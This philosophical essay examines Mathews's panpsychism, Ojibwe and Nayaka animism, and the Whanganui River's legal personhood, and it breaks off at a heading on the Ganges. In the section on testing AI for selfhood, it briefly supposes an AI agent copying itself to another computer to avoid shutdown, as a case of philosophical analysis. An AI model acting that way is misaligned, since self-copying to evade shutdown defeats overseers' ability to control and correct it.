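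The most practical advice comes from an earlier article, *Becoming Native* (Mathews, 1999), which shares its main title with another chapter of the book. Mathews tells readers to love their world "whatever it contains". They should be friendly to their computer and car, maintain them well, shine them often and keep them indefinitely. Anyone who has to part with them should give them to someone who will be equally fond of them. Homeowners might decide never to sell, make a cave for bats under the eaves and bury their pets in the yard. Even an ugly street can become precious to someone who once read an important letter under its lamp post. Mathews adds that old buildings acquire a certain identity simply by existing for a long time, so planners should build on or modify them rather than erase them.

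Mathews offers this advice as an experiment in which people treat things "as though they were ensouled" and see whether the world responds. Her "as if" starts with duties, unlike the one Plumwood attacked in Dennett.

Mathews gives several reasons for keeping things. She says that matter has an inner presence, which would apply equally to any car. She also says that people's relationships with things make those things precious. This is relational respect, and it explains why an owner should be loyal to one car and not to an identical one in the next street. A further reason is indirect, since people who keep what they have will buy less and do less damage to the environment.

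### An old car and its replacement

Suppose a woman has driven the same petrol car for twenty years. It burns a lot of fuel and needs a new clutch, and a dealer offers her a good trade-in price towards an electric car.

A driver who follows Mathews's account of selves when deciding whether to replace her old car with an electric one will consider everyone affected, including other people and the animals and plants harmed by exhaust fumes, mining and manufacturing. She may find that the electric car does less harm over its lifetime, or that the harm from making a new car would outweigh the savings if she drives very little. She does not have to consider the old car for its own sake, because it makes no effort to keep itself in existence that scrapping it would frustrate.

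In the 1999 article, Mathews tells people not to trade a machine in for a new model "unless this is truly necessary", so the woman should normally pay for the clutch and keep the car she has. But Mathews also says that people probably will not want to use a highly destructive technology, because it would harm other things in the world they love. They should adapt it to another use rather than vilify it. The woman might have a mechanic fit an electric motor, or let the car grow old as a shelter for hens. If neither is possible, she could give it away, though the new owner would burn the petrol instead.

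Under Mathews's definition of a self, a car cannot be a victim, even though she describes careless disposal as breaking faith with it. Elsewhere in the article she suggests that the victim is the world. She calls passing over what is at hand a slap in the face to the world, because each thing is a face that the world presents. On this view, the woman who scraps her car for no good reason wrongs the universe, which is a Self, rather than the car.

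This makes the two parts of Mathews's thought consistent, but it is unclear how scrapping the car leaves the universe worse off. The steel and rubber remain in the universe, and the new car is part of it too. The woman, however, loses twenty years of shared history with the car. That seems to be her reason for keeping it, and she could accept that reason without believing in a cosmic subject.

### Testing an AI system for selfhood

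Applying Mathews's definition of a self to AI extends her view, and the conclusions here are not hers. A chatbot that answers questions clearly does not meet the definition, because it does nothing to keep itself running, and the engineers who maintain its servers do so for their company or its customers.

Needing engineers' help does not by itself disqualify a machine, since a human baby also depends on others to survive. But a baby's body turns milk into more of itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when the battery is low does a little to keep itself running, but it cannot repair a worn brush or grow a new one. Mathews's definition does not specify how much self-maintenance is enough. Nor does it require a self to be natural, so a machine that continually rebuilt itself might qualify even though people had made it.

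An AI agent that copied itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown would come closer than a chatbot to being a self in Mathews's sense. But it might do this only because it could not finish its task if someone switched it off. If it would delete itself just as readily to serve the task, then it values its existence only as a means and lacks the interest that defines a self. Its behaviour during a single shutdown would not show whether it had that interest.

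As with the hill, it is unclear what the name refers to. The thing that survives might be the file of numbers that training produced, one running copy of the program, or the agent together with its stored notes. One copy can stop while another continues. Anyone claiming that an AI system maintains itself would have to say which of these "itself" refers to, and the system's own activity, not just what people call it, would have to mark that boundary.

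If a machine did pass, Mathews's metaphysics would make it easier to regard as a subject. Many materialists would still ask whether silicon can be conscious, but Mathews already sees the universe as a field of subjectivity, and a self as a place where that field has organised itself into a relatively separate centre. On this view, what a self is made of should matter less than how it is organised.

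Her advice about growing old with one's possessions requires no such test. She explicitly included computers, and someone who followed the advice might keep using an old AI model that still did its job. But the advice fits hardware better, because a computer's case gets scratched and its fan begins to rattle, while a stored model does not age and only falls behind newer ones.

### Whether a cosmic subject explains too much

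Mathews takes the unity of the universe as a sign that it has an indivisible mind, and she explains its variety by saying that the same mind has divided itself. Her theory seems to fit a universe with more unity or more variety than ours equally well. She also remarks that a self-expanding universe is consistent with modern cosmology, but many theories are consistent with an expanding universe without being supported by it.

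The same difficulty affects her evidence from experience. Mathews believes that when people address the universe, it can answer them through arrangements of things, an exchange she calls **ontopoetics**. For example, a group might act out an Aboriginal story about how colour came into a black-and-white landscape, and a rainbow might appear over them. Someone who calls on Jesus in the morning may get lost in the afternoon and come upon a green hill like Calvary. But a walker passes many things in an afternoon, and can probably find a reply among them if they are looking for one. If no rainbow appears, a believer can say that the world chose not to answer.

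Mathews (2006) defends her panpsychism partly by arguing, in *Beyond Modernity and Tradition*, that scientists study what people can observe, so their methods could never have shown that matter lacks an unobservable inner side. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks physics has refuted panpsychism, but it does not support her version over any other theory about what nobody can observe.

In 1999 Mathews also accepted that her beliefs "may simply turn out to be false". She said that believing in panpsychism can make a person open to contact with the world, but cannot make the world respond. Rigby sees some circularity in a related argument, because people must accept panpsychism before they can take these experiences as evidence for it. Rigby also reports that Mathews is less interested in proving a theory than in relating to the world, and that she warns against reading every misfortune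 as a punishment.

Her more recent work emphasises practice even more. Mathews (2023), in *But is holistic theory even possible?*, again presents living-cosmos panpsychism as an alternative to the way modern science breaks the world into parts. Mathews (2026), in *The elusive feeling of the real*, argues that modern individuals may be able to collaborate with a local landscape and so get first-hand glimpses of Indigenous cosmology and consciousness, and she describes one such practice from her own experience. Mathews gives plenty of practical advice, whereas the 2024 papers about whether electrons have moral standing drew almost none from their conclusions. However, her advice depends on experiences that a sceptic will interpret differently.

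### When the given is bad

A coal-fired power station or a motorway through a poor neighbourhood is as much a part of the given world as an old church. If people ought to cherish what exists, they may end up protecting things that should be removed.

Mathews has several replies. Her advice on destructive technology allows people to stop using the power station and convert the building to another use. In her 2005 summary she rejects the idea that the only alternative to modern progress is to stand still and accept poverty and disease. People can change things by working with what is already under way, as a sailor works with the wind, so that the new keeps the history of the old. She also does not ask anyone to accept injustice as a given. Rigby reports that Mathews expects non-Indigenous Australians to acknowledge the violence of colonisation and pay compensation for it before they can claim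 to belong to the land. Rigby also thinks that a society of people who kept and repaired their things would undermine capitalist ownership and consumption.

Oppermann is less satisfied, asking whether a home where people keep everything until it falls apart would become a junk yard. She says Mathews never takes up the question in the rest of the book. The book does describe a farm in Western Australia that Mathews's friend Julia built from discarded things, which shows that one capable person can make such a place work. Oppermann also notes Mathews's admission that some individuals will suffer when people let things take their course. Mathews answers that people should develop ways of preserving themselves that fit with letting be, but she does not say who should bear the losses in the meantime.

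Mathews declines on principle to supply rules for such cases. In her 2006 paper, she says that nobody can state the universe's purposes definitively, so people have to work out afresh in each situation how things are unfolding and fit their actions to that. This could be hard with a dam. The free-flowing river was the given before anyone built the dam, but eighty years later the dam is part of the given too, and swallows nest in its walls. The fish that can no longer swim upstream are selves, and perhaps the river's ecosystem is too, which is a strong reason to remove the dam. Mathews's objection to demolishing factories for the sake of lost woodland is a reason to leave it standing. She might prefer to adapt it by opening the gates and letting the concrete crumble, but if the gates are too high for the fish to reach, they will remain blocked until the concrete gives way.

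## The Ojibwe stones and the idea of persons who are not human

In Mathews's theory every stone has the same standing, but an Ojibwe elder in Manitoba distinguished among them. The American anthropologist Irving Hallowell did fieldwork among the Ojibwe, or Anishinaabe, of the Berens River in the 1930s, according to *A. Irving Hallowell's research on the Ojibwe animism*. He once asked the elder whether all the stones they could see were alive. The man thought for a long while and replied, "No! But some are." Hallowell published the exchange in *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960), and in recent decades scholars of animism have argued over what the elder meant.

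### A question about grammar

Ojibwe nouns fall into two classes, which Europeans labelled "animate" and "inanimate". The animate class includes people and animals, but also the sun, thunder, stones, kettles, pipes and some trees. Hallowell wanted to know whether people who used the animate form for a stone also thought the stone was alive.

The linguist Joseph Greenberg doubted that grammar could reveal this. He argued that the class was only a fact about the language unless speakers behaved in some common way towards everything in it. French speakers use a feminine noun for a table without thinking that tables are female. Hallowell accepted that no Ojibwe speaker could state a rule for the two classes, but he thought the grammar went together with a certain openness. He would never have expected a stone to do anything, whereas his hosts allowed that one might and let experience decide.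 He also rejected the anthropologist Diamond Jenness's claim that for the Ojibwe all objects have life. If they did, the language's inanimate class would be puzzling.

### What the stones did

The elder said he had seen a stone move while his father was leading the Midewiwin, a ceremony of the Ojibwe medicine society. His father walked around the tent once or twice, went back to his place and began to sing, and a big round stone rolled along the path he had taken. The elder said he had seen this several times and that others had seen it too. He also gave Hallowell a smooth pebble about two inches long and advised him to keep it in a tin box or it might "go".

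Hallowell's friend Chief Berens owned a boulder with contours like eyes and a mouth. The chief's great-grandfather, Yellow Legs, had learned in a dream that it lay on an island in Lake Winnipeg, and had sent two men to fetch it. When he tapped it with a new knife during the Midewiwin, the boulder opened its mouth, and he took out a small leather bag of medicine. By Hallowell's time it no longer did this. Another man, Ketegas, kept an egg-shaped stone in a leather case he had made for it. Twice he lent it to sick people overnight, and both times he found it in his own pocket in the morning. He told Hallowell that he could make it move, but he didn't demonstrate.

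One stone was even said to have answered a question. A white trader digging in his potato patch turned up a large boulder like the chief's. He sent for John Duck, the leader of a similar ceremony called the *wabano*, and told him it must belong to his pavilion. John Duck did not seem pleased. He bent down and asked the boulder in a low voice whether it had ever been in the pavilion, and he reported that it said no.

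All these stones are grammatically animate, but Hallowell did not treat them all as persons. He wrote that the rolling stone demonstrated the power of the ceremony's leader and had not moved by its own choice. John Duck came closer to treating a stone as a person, since he spoke to it and accepted its answer. But Hallowell warned against inferring that the Ojibwe necessarily think of such stones as persons. The stones are among the weaker examples of his idea, though they have become the best known.

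### What Hallowell meant by a person

Thunder is a clearer case. During a summer storm, an old man was sitting in a tent with his wife. After a clap of thunder he asked her, "Did you hear what was said?" She replied that she hadn't caught it. They took the sound for the voice of a Thunder Bird, one of a family of beings who hunt, dance, marry and sometimes take human form. Hallowell called such beings **other-than-human persons**. The Ojibwe call them "our grandfathers", a term they also use for human elders. Both kinds of grandfather can share their power with a younger person and impose prohibitions in return.

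To the Ojibwe, a person need not look human, because persons can change their appearance. Hallowell concluded that persons share an enduring inner part, on which awareness, memory, will and speech depend. He also objected to saying that the Ojibwe "personify" the sun. Personifying it would mean first seeing a lifeless object and then giving it a character, and he found no evidence that they did this.

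On this account, other-than-human persons are moral patients. They have minds and can take offence, like Matachi's horned snakes. Relationships matter a great deal in Hallowell's essay, but they are between beings who each have an inner life. Later writers shifted the emphasis to the relationship itself.

### Stones that came towards people

Nurit Bird-David, an Israeli anthropologist, studied the Nayaka, a small community of hunter-gatherers in the forests of the Nilgiri region in South India. *"Animism" Revisited* (Bird-David, 1999) describes how a woman named Devi pointed out a stone standing on a mud platform among the huts. Devi said she had been digging for roots in the forest when the stone came towards her. Another woman had been resting under a tree when a stone jumped onto her lap. Both women took their stones home to live with them. The Nayaka called these stones *devaru*, which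 Bird-David translates as "superpersons", but regarded the many other stones in the area as ordinary stones.

The Nayaka made similar distinctions among elephants. One man saw an elephant walk harmlessly between the houses at night, and another met one that looked straight into his eyes. Each man called the elephant he saw a devaru. A third man heard a lone elephant and regarded it as just an elephant. He judged from the sound that it was dangerous and went another way.

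Bird-David uses these cases to reverse Tylor's account of animism, in which people first decide that a hill has a soul and then treat it accordingly. According to Bird-David, the Nayaka make other beings into persons "as and when and because" they deal with them. They treat humans similarly, counting as kin anyone who regularly shares food and space with them, including the anthropologist.

The Nayaka maintain their ties with the devaru at two-day gatherings, which each settlement holds about once a year. Men in trance speak as the devaru, who complain that the offerings are meagre or that the event began late. The Nayaka complain in turn that the devaru neglect them. Somebody has to keep the conversation going at all times, and during dull stretches Bird-David listened to the devaru so that the others could do their chores. She thinks the gatherings train people to notice when an animal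 or a stone responds to them.

Bird-David's theory explains why one stone matters and the next one doesn't, which panpsychism could not do. But in Devi's story the stone acted first by coming towards her, and she did not say that she had made it a person. The theory is better at explaining how Devi learned to notice such events than at explaining what happened in the forest.

In 1993, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie had explained animism as a by-product of a sensible habit. An animal that is unsure whether something is alive does best to assume that it is, because the opposite mistake could be far more dangerous. Bird-David replied that people talk to things most when they have no such doubts, as with the plants they grow, the cars they love and the computers they use. Her reply weakens Guthrie's explanation, but people's fondness for a car is not evidence that the car is a person.

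If a stone becomes a person through people's dealings with it, it is not a person to someone who refuses to deal with it. A quarry manager who had always ignored Devi's stone could then crush it without wronging it. Bird-David could answer that the manager would still have destroyed a member of Devi's family. That gives Devi a strong complaint against him, but it doesn't show that he wronged the stone.

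### Personhood as good manners

Graham Harvey, a scholar of religion at the Open University, puts more weight on how the other being behaves. In *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, Harvey (2017) argues that anyone who wants to be a person has to act like one, by local manners. Persons share, and give and receive gifts. Someone who hoards power or goods is antisocial, whether human or not. A visitor may have to learn the customs, such as whether to bring tobacco or beer and whether to expect anything in return.

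One of Hallowell's stories shows such manners in a dangerous encounter. A hunter named Birchstick shot at a bear and missed, and it charged before he could reload. He held it off with the butt of his gun. Then he remembered his father saying that bears always understand what people tell them, and he told it to go away if it wanted to live. The bear let go of the gun and walked off, and Birchstick did not bother it again. Each gave way to the other, as Harvey would expect of persons, though a zoologist could explain the bear's retreat without supposing that it understood him.

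Harvey reads the elder's answer about the stones the same way. In a later essay, *Recovering Kinship*, he names the man as Kiiwiich and says that he was concerned to improve relationships rather than to sort the living from the lifeless. On this reading, all stones might be animate in theory, but only some had active relationships with some human beings. Harvey complains that theorists lose this point when they fold "some stones" into larger categories such as "nature", "materiality" or "ceremonial objects". The complaint is fair, because citing the elder to show that the Ojibwe respect nature applies his answer to all the stones he excluded.

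But Harvey's interpretation goes well beyond the long pause and few words that Hallowell recorded. Hallowell connected the answer with stones that people had seen move. John Duck's conversation gives Harvey better support, because Duck asked the boulder where it had been, not whether it was alive. Yet asking a stone anything makes sense only if one thinks it might answer.

### Respect for what one kills

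The Ojibwe hunted animals that they regarded as persons. In spring they addressed bears in their dens, asked them to come out and be killed, and apologised to them. After a kill, a hunter had to treat the remains properly, which could mean throwing the bones into water. Each species had a "master", an other-than-human person who might withhold game from a hunter who mistreated the remains and leave him to starve.

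Cruelty could bring the same punishment. In one story, a man fell ill because he had tortured a *windigo*, a cannibal giant, after killing it. The Ojibwe thought it necessary to kill a windigo, so his offence was the torture. Hallowell found that they drew a general distinction between necessary killing, for food or defence, and unnecessary cruelty. This distinction would also allow people to make considerable use of persons who are not human. In one myth, Great Hare chips pieces off Flint, who is a person, and tells him that they may be useful to human beings some day.

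Showing respect was also partly a way of staying safe. Hallowell's friends warned him that a pleasant old man might be a sorcerer, and that a bear near the camp at night might be one in disguise. This caution makes it hard to say what the hunter owed to the bear itself. He may have been sorry for the bear, afraid of its master, or both.

The Eveny of Siberia also treat the animals they hunt as persons with feelings, yet they exploit those feelings and evidently may deceive the animals. Swancutt describes how a hunter may bring a child along so that the animal's spirit will pity the child and let the hunter kill the animal. The hunter then begs the spirit not to take revenge.

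The stones received modest attention by comparison: a leather case, a place among the houses, some food, a polite question. Hallowell mentions no rule against breaking ordinary rock, so his hosts' regard for particular stones gives little support to a general duty to leave stones alone.

### Masks, drums and a borrowed pipe

Plumwood's rule that a tool's purposes belong to its maker does not fit some of Harvey's examples from the Zuni, a people of the American Southwest. A Zuni *koko* mask is always a person, even if an outsider made it and thought it was only a replica. A prayer-stick becomes a person through careful work and an exchange of gifts, receiving life from its maker and from the gifts of the turkey, the eagle, the summer birds and cotton. Harvey compares prayer-sticks with scientists' microscopes, which people also trust because somebody made them with care.

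The Nayaka bring out knives, bells, bracelets and cups along with the devaru stones at their gatherings, and keep them safely in a box the rest of the time. Matthews reports in *Ojibwe Personhood* that Anishinaabe people often speak of ceremonial objects as *wiikanag*, or ritual brothers, and treat them as such. *Naamiwan's drum* (Matthews 2016) follows one such object, the water drum of a famous medicine man. A Canadian museum gave the drum and forty other artefacts to an American Anishinaabe group that had no connection with the family or community the drum came from. The family waited many years to get it back, and the museum recovered only half of the other artefacts. Another Anishinaabe group might seem a reasonable home for the drum if it is simply Anishinaabe heritage, but not if it is a ritual brother to people in the community it came from.

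Pipes belong to the same grammatical class as stones, and as with stones, grammar is a poor guide to which of them are persons. Hallowell mentions a man who asked to borrow one of his pipes because the man's wife had taken his own for the morning. Nobody in that story treats a pipe as a person. Some ceremonial pipes may be different, but one would have to ask the people who keep them.

Other peoples differ from the Ojibwe over what counts as a person, and animists have no common view of artefacts. Swancutt cites an elderly hunter of the Yukaghir, in Siberia, who said that animals, trees and rivers are "people like us" because they move, grow and breathe. He thought stones, skis and food were also alive, but were not people because they could not move. The Chewong of the Malaysian rainforest came to recognise Japanese aeroplanes as conscious spirit-guides after some flew over their forest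 during the Second World War.

### Oppy's tests

The philosopher Graham Oppy thinks people should not be animists about stones or artefacts. He distinguishes two kinds of animism. **Ontological animism** is the belief in additional beings, such as spirits or non-physical souls. **Ideological animism** credits familiar things with properties that most people think they lack, without adding any new beings. He judges whether something is animate by asking whether it is alive, moves independently, acts, has experiences and thinks.

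A roundworm passes most of these tests, though Oppy is unsure whether it has experiences. Rivers and volcanoes involve movement, but he sees little reason to think that any geological feature is alive, and even less to think that it feels or thinks. He also finds it hard to take seriously the claim that artefacts are animate. He thinks there is usually another explanation for what people say and do about such things. They may venerate a mountain for what it signifies or for what they believe lives in it. Some Amazonian fishermen banned nets partly because nets "fish by themselves". They meant that a man with a net just waits for the fish instead of hunting them with a harpoon, not that the net is alive.

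Oppy also doubts that animism would do much for the environment. He argues that even if the atmosphere had a mind, we would have no reason to think it objected to carbon dioxide, since it has contained far more greenhouse gas in the past. Recognising a mind also doesn't make people care about it, since murderous psychopaths know that their victims can suffer. Oppy holds that rivers and forests are valuable in themselves, and he accuses the new animists of making value depend on an inner life. This criticism fits Hallowell's account of what persons have in common better than it fits Bird-David, who starts from relationships.

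He concedes that "sentience" and "cognition" are European terms that may fit Indigenous ideas badly, and that people can care for rivers without believing that rivers feel anything. A woman who keeps a stone by her house and shares food with it need not be claiming anything that his tests could refute. He and the elder would also agree that stones in general are not alive.

But people who honour stones often make such claims. John Duck said that a boulder had answered him, and Ketegas said that his stone had come home. If no stone has ever spoken or travelled by itself, both men were mistaken. Harvey cannot entirely avoid the tests either, because he describes persons as wilfully responsive and communicative, and a wilful response is an action.

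The evidence for these events is thin. Hallowell does not report seeing any himself, and he names only John Duck as a witness to the boulder's reply. But Hallowell's hosts did not believe everything they heard. When a boy of about twelve said he had seen a Thunder Bird lying on the rocks, his elders were sceptical until a man who had dreamed of one confirmed the description. The elders were checking the boy's story by their own standards, though Oppy would hardly accept a dream as confirmation.

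Whether Oppy's argument applies therefore depends on what someone means by calling a stone a person. If they mean that the boulder understood John Duck, then he could have insulted it, and Oppy's reasons for doubting that it understood anything are relevant. If they only mean that people include it in their conversations and exchanges, those reasons don't matter, but it is hard to see how anyone could insult the boulder. Breaking it might well hurt the people who talked to it, though.

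### Whether the new animism describes real people

Many people whom scholars call animists don't use the word. When Harvey asked the Chickasaw writer Linda Hogan for an essay on animism, she replied that tribal peoples' kinship with the living world "is simply called tradition". By Harvey's account, Bird-David now thinks the word "person" can sound too systematic and philosophical for the close, everyday dealings of a very small community, and she has said she prefers "relatives". Harvey adds that scholars can be too solemn to notice the humour in these relationships. The Nayaka's bickering with the devaru over catering is an example of what they might miss.

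A more substantial difficulty is that some Yukaghir classify things by their souls. They say that things which stay still have only one soul, while people, animals and trees have additional souls that make them move, grow and breathe. This is a theory about what things have inside them, of the kind Tylor described, and it doesn't fit the contrast new animists tend to draw between people who relate to things and modern Westerners who classify them.

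The Nayaka have added crops and livestock to hunting and gathering since Bird-David first lived with them. *How persons become things* reports that they treat both forest and domesticated animals and plants as sentient companions in some cases and as objects in others, depending on who approaches them, when and for what purpose. This agrees with what Bird-David heard about the elephants. It also makes the Nayaka seem less exotic, since a European farmer may name one hen and send the others to slaughter.

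If duties come from relationships, people can avoid them by staying out of the relationship. Swancutt mentions young Christians among the Bidayuh of Borneo who wanted to leave their parents' animism behind. Some chose to forget the rules for dealing with spirits, or never properly learned them, because people thought the spirits forgave ignorance more readily than carelessness.

The same policy might suit a mining company. In *About a Stone*, Reinert considers a sacrifice stone in northern Norway, in an area where a coastal mine is being developed, and asks how far ideas of harm and vulnerability extend. On Bird-David's account, a company with no previous involvement with the stone would have no relationship with it to betray, but would still have to answer to anyone who did have one. John Duck might have added that the stone itself should be consulted before anyone moved it.

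## The Whanganui River as a legal person, and laws that refuse this to rivers and AI

The Whanganui River, in New Zealand's North Island, has two official spokespeople because Parliament made it a legal person in 2017. The sacrifice stone in Norway has no official representative to deal with mining companies. **Legal personhood** is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law and to act in court. Companies have it too, and hardly anyone thinks a company can suffer, so the river's status does not by itself show that people can wrong it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws refusing personhood to both natural features and artificial intelligence.

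### An ancestor with its own consciousness

Rāwiri (2022), a descendant of Whanganui Iwi, describes the tribe's legal philosophy in *Te Awa Tupua, Indigenous Law and Decolonisation*. The philosophy starts from *mouri*, a sacred life energy. The earth, the sky, the water and the people of the river all exist as mouri, and each is a living being with its own consciousness. Whanganui custom does not distinguish between animate and inanimate things. Every river has its own mouri, so no two rivers are the same, just as no two people are. Rāwiri gives only a restricted account because, by custom, the hapū (smaller kin groups within the iwi) keep the full knowledge to themselves.

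This claim is broader than that of the Ojibwe elder, who thought only some stones were alive, and it resembles panpsychism in scope. But unlike a panpsychist's electron, the river has relatives and a history with people. It is a *tupuna*, an ancestor, who provides for the life along it, and Whanganui people count themselves as junior relatives of that life. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New Zealand river's personhood status offers hope to Māori*, a paddler named Nepia says that his ancestors inhabit the river and that each dip of his paddle gives them a massage.

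On this account, people can wrong the river. Rāwiri quotes the Whanganui leader Hikaia Amohia, who said that interference with the river lowers its *mana*, or vitality, and reduces it to a product. Amohia added that the damage also harms the people in mind, body and spirit. Whanganui people say "I am the River and the River is me," which means that an observer cannot consider their loss separately from the river's, as one could with a seamstress and her needle.

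### From the riverbed to the river

Fourteen Whanganui leaders signed the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. According to Rāwiri, they later rejected any suggestion that they had signed away their nationhood. The Crown took control of the river anyway, and it admits much of what followed in New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. From the mid-1880s, the Crown removed the iwi's eel and lamprey weirs so that steamboats could pass, and courts convicted people who tried to protect them. A 1903 law declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. The Crown and others also dug out large amounts of gravel without compensating the iwi.

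The iwi went to court in 1938, and the case lasted until 1962. They regarded the river as a single whole, but English law did not recognise a claim to the whole river, so they had to ask for title to the riverbed. Several courts found that the iwi had held the riverbed in 1840, but the iwi eventually lost the case. The Crown then diverted the headwaters for the Tongariro power scheme without consulting them.

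In 1990 the Whanganui iwi took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi. The Tribunal reported in 1999 that the iwi had possessed the river and never sold it. Negotiators signed a settlement in August 2014, and an Act of Parliament gave it legal force in March 2017.

Personhood let both sides avoid choosing between Crown and iwi ownership, because the Crown's parts of the riverbed could now belong to the river. Gerrard Albert, the iwi's lead negotiator, said the result approximated in law the iwi's view that the river is a living being.

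### Two clauses and two spokespeople

Parliament described the river and set its legal status in separate sections of the Act. Section 12 recognises Te Awa Tupua, the river's name as a person, as "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and has both physical and metaphysical elements. Section 14 gives it "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Company law has many similar clauses, but no equivalent of section 12.

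Mathews doubted that a hill has any clear identity of its own. Parliament gave the river one by defining it to include its tributaries, its connected lakes and wetlands, and all their beds. If a flood cuts a new channel through certain kinds of Crown land, the new bed passes to Te Awa Tupua.

Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the nominators appoint both jointly. The two office-holders must act in the river's interests, look after its land and run its fund. The NZ Herald reported that the first pair, Dame Tariana Turia, a former government minister, and Turama Hawira, a tribal historian, took office in November 2017. An advisory group supports Te Pou Tupua. A separate strategy group of up to 17 members includes representatives of iwi, councils, farming, tourism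 and Genesis Energy, which runs the power scheme.

The settlement included NZ$80 million in financial redress, NZ$30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and NZ$1 million to set up the legal framework, according to the Whanganui Chronicle. The redress compensated the iwi. The river itself holds the fund, and applicants compete for grants from the Crown's contribution to it.

### Taking water from a legal person

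Suppose a farmer wants to take water from a tributary to irrigate her pasture. She needs permission from the council but not from Te Pou Tupua, the river's spokespeople, because the Act doesn't give the river ownership of its water. The council may decide that Te Pou Tupua is an "affected person" in her case. It must take the river's status into account and explain in any written decision how it did so. It may then refuse her because of that status or let her take the water. If she also wants to build on a part of the bed that the river owns, she may need Te Pou Tupua to agree.

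Under ordinary planning law, a council disregards harm to a person who has accepted it in writing, such as a neighbour who agrees to put up with noise. Parliament made an exception for the river. Even if Te Pou Tupua approves the farmer's plan, the council must still consider how the plan would affect the river. This is one of the clearest places where the law treats the river's interests as distinct from the wishes of the people who speak for it.

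The Act contains few outright prohibitions. Nobody may sell or mortgage the riverbed land that passed from the Crown to Te Awa Tupua, or trade under the river's name without permission. Private property rights, public access and existing consents continue. The power scheme could therefore keep diverting the headwaters, although the Crown acknowledges in the Act that the diversion "remains a significant grievance" for the iwi. Iwi members regained the ability, lost in the 1880s, to build eel and lamprey weirs, subject to agreed rules and fishing permits.

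### The port, the strategy and the water

Most writing about the Act concerns legal theory. *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) instead examines how people were applying it, through more than 30 interviews held in late 2022 and early 2023. One of its two cases is the port at the river's mouth, where a project is dredging the harbour and stabilising the banks. A group of hapū oversees how the partners apply the Act, and staff and contractors attend inductions on the river's values. Planning law usually requires developers to avoid, remedy or mitigate damage, but the port's own framework sets the more demanding aim of restoring the river's former abundance.

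Cribb and colleagues conclude that these values have mattered more in practice than the river's legal personhood. They call the arrangement "an Indigenous law model, not a rights of nature model". Cribb descends from the river's tribes, and the body that represents the iwi under the settlement supported the research. Their study gives good evidence that people around the river now make decisions differently, but it doesn't measure whether the river is healthier.

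The limited evidence on the river's health is not encouraging. The Department of Conservation describes a survey that found excellent ecological health at four sites and poorer health at the others, especially in areas of pasture, with an overall decline since the previous survey. This doesn't prove that the Act failed, because farming affects the river whatever its legal status, and the decline might have been worse without the Act.

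The strategy group has finished its plan for the river, according to The Revelator. Councils must reconsider their own plans in light of it but need not change them. Their duties to the river also operate largely through the Resource Management Act, which the government has set out to replace. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee reported back on two bills to replace it. The National Party's *Better planning for growth and environment* (2026) presents the bills as making it easier to build homes and infrastructure. If the new laws required less of councils, Te Awa Tupua would still be a legal person, but that status would protect it less.

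The river settlement did not deal with the iwi's land claims either. The National Party's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui* reports that the last of the region's four large groups signed its own agreement in May 2026, for NZ$30 million in financial and commercial redress and the return of 27 sites.

### Taranaki Maunga

Parliament has granted legal personhood in two other settlements. News Wire's *NZ Treaty of Waitangi Settlements Explorer* lists one for Te Urewera, a forested former national park, in 2014, and one for Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, in 2025. The Crown confiscated the mountain in 1865, after war with the region's Māori, who regard it as an ancestor.

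The 2025 law made Taranaki and its neighbouring peaks a legal person named Te Kāhui Tupua, which it describes, like the river, as a living and indivisible whole. The land of the national park passed from the Crown to Te Kāhui Tupua. Eight people speak for it, four from the local iwi and four appointed by the Minister of Conservation. The law also dropped the colonial name, Mount Egmont. The law provided no money, because the eight iwi of the region settle their financial claims separately. The mountain is still in a national park and open to the public.

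### A being, a relationship or redress

Section 12 seems to recognise the river as a being. The Crown itself acknowledges that the river is a living whole, rather than only reporting that the iwi believe this. Te Pou Tupua's duty to act in the river's interests also has the form of a duty owed to the river itself. But a later part of the Act bases this recognition on the customs and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi. A member of Parliament who thought the river was only water could have voted for it out of respect for the iwi.

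The Crown apologised to the iwi and hapū, their ancestors and their descendants for breaching the Treaty and for damaging the "special relationship" between the people and the river. Whanganui people may feel that an apology to their ancestors includes the river, but the Crown's wording makes the people the injured party. The World Future Council, which gave the Act a policy award in 2025, praised it in similar terms. In Te Ao Māori News' *Groundbreaking New Zealand law wins global award* (2025), the council says the Act reflects an ancestral relationship and gives the iwi the legal means to protect the river.

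Parliament also defined the river's "health and well-being" to include social, cultural and economic well-being. It is hard to see how a river could prosper economically apart from the people who live by it, so the definition suits the idea that the river and its people are one. It also makes it easier to argue that a busier port is good for the river. Together, these clauses give the most support to redress and to relational respect. Parliament recognised the river as a living being, but gave it no veto over the taking of its water.

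Māori critics object to that imbalance. Rāwiri considers the settlement a first step and only a partial recognition of Whanganui law. In Rāwiri's view, the last step will come when the river determines the decisions that affect it, instead of just taking part in them. Simon (2026) is harsher, arguing in *The limits of legal personhood* that the state has adopted Māori ideas about the river while keeping its own authority over land and water. Simon calls this "managed inclusion" and wants the Crown to return authority to Māori.

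Simon also finds it paradoxical that the river can be a legal subject only through human representatives. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because babies and companies need representatives too, and Whanganui leaders spoke for the river long before 2017. The more serious complaint is that a minister of the government that diverted the headwaters nominates one of the river's two representatives. Cribb and colleagues found that hapū do have real influence at the port, which partly answers Simon, but the port is one project whose partners had agreed to work that way.

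The legal scholar Reynecke asks whether the grandeur of personhood has distracted people from its practical effect on public power, and whether it might be purely symbolic. The rule about written consent shows that it has some legal effect. Still, Parliament could have given the river a fund, a guardian and secure title to its bed without calling it a person. The word mainly brings the law's description of the river closer to the iwi's own terms. Adrian Rurawhe, a Māori member of Parliament, told the NZ Herald that Māori had not changed their view of the world, and that other people were catching up with it.

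### The Ganges and the Yamuna

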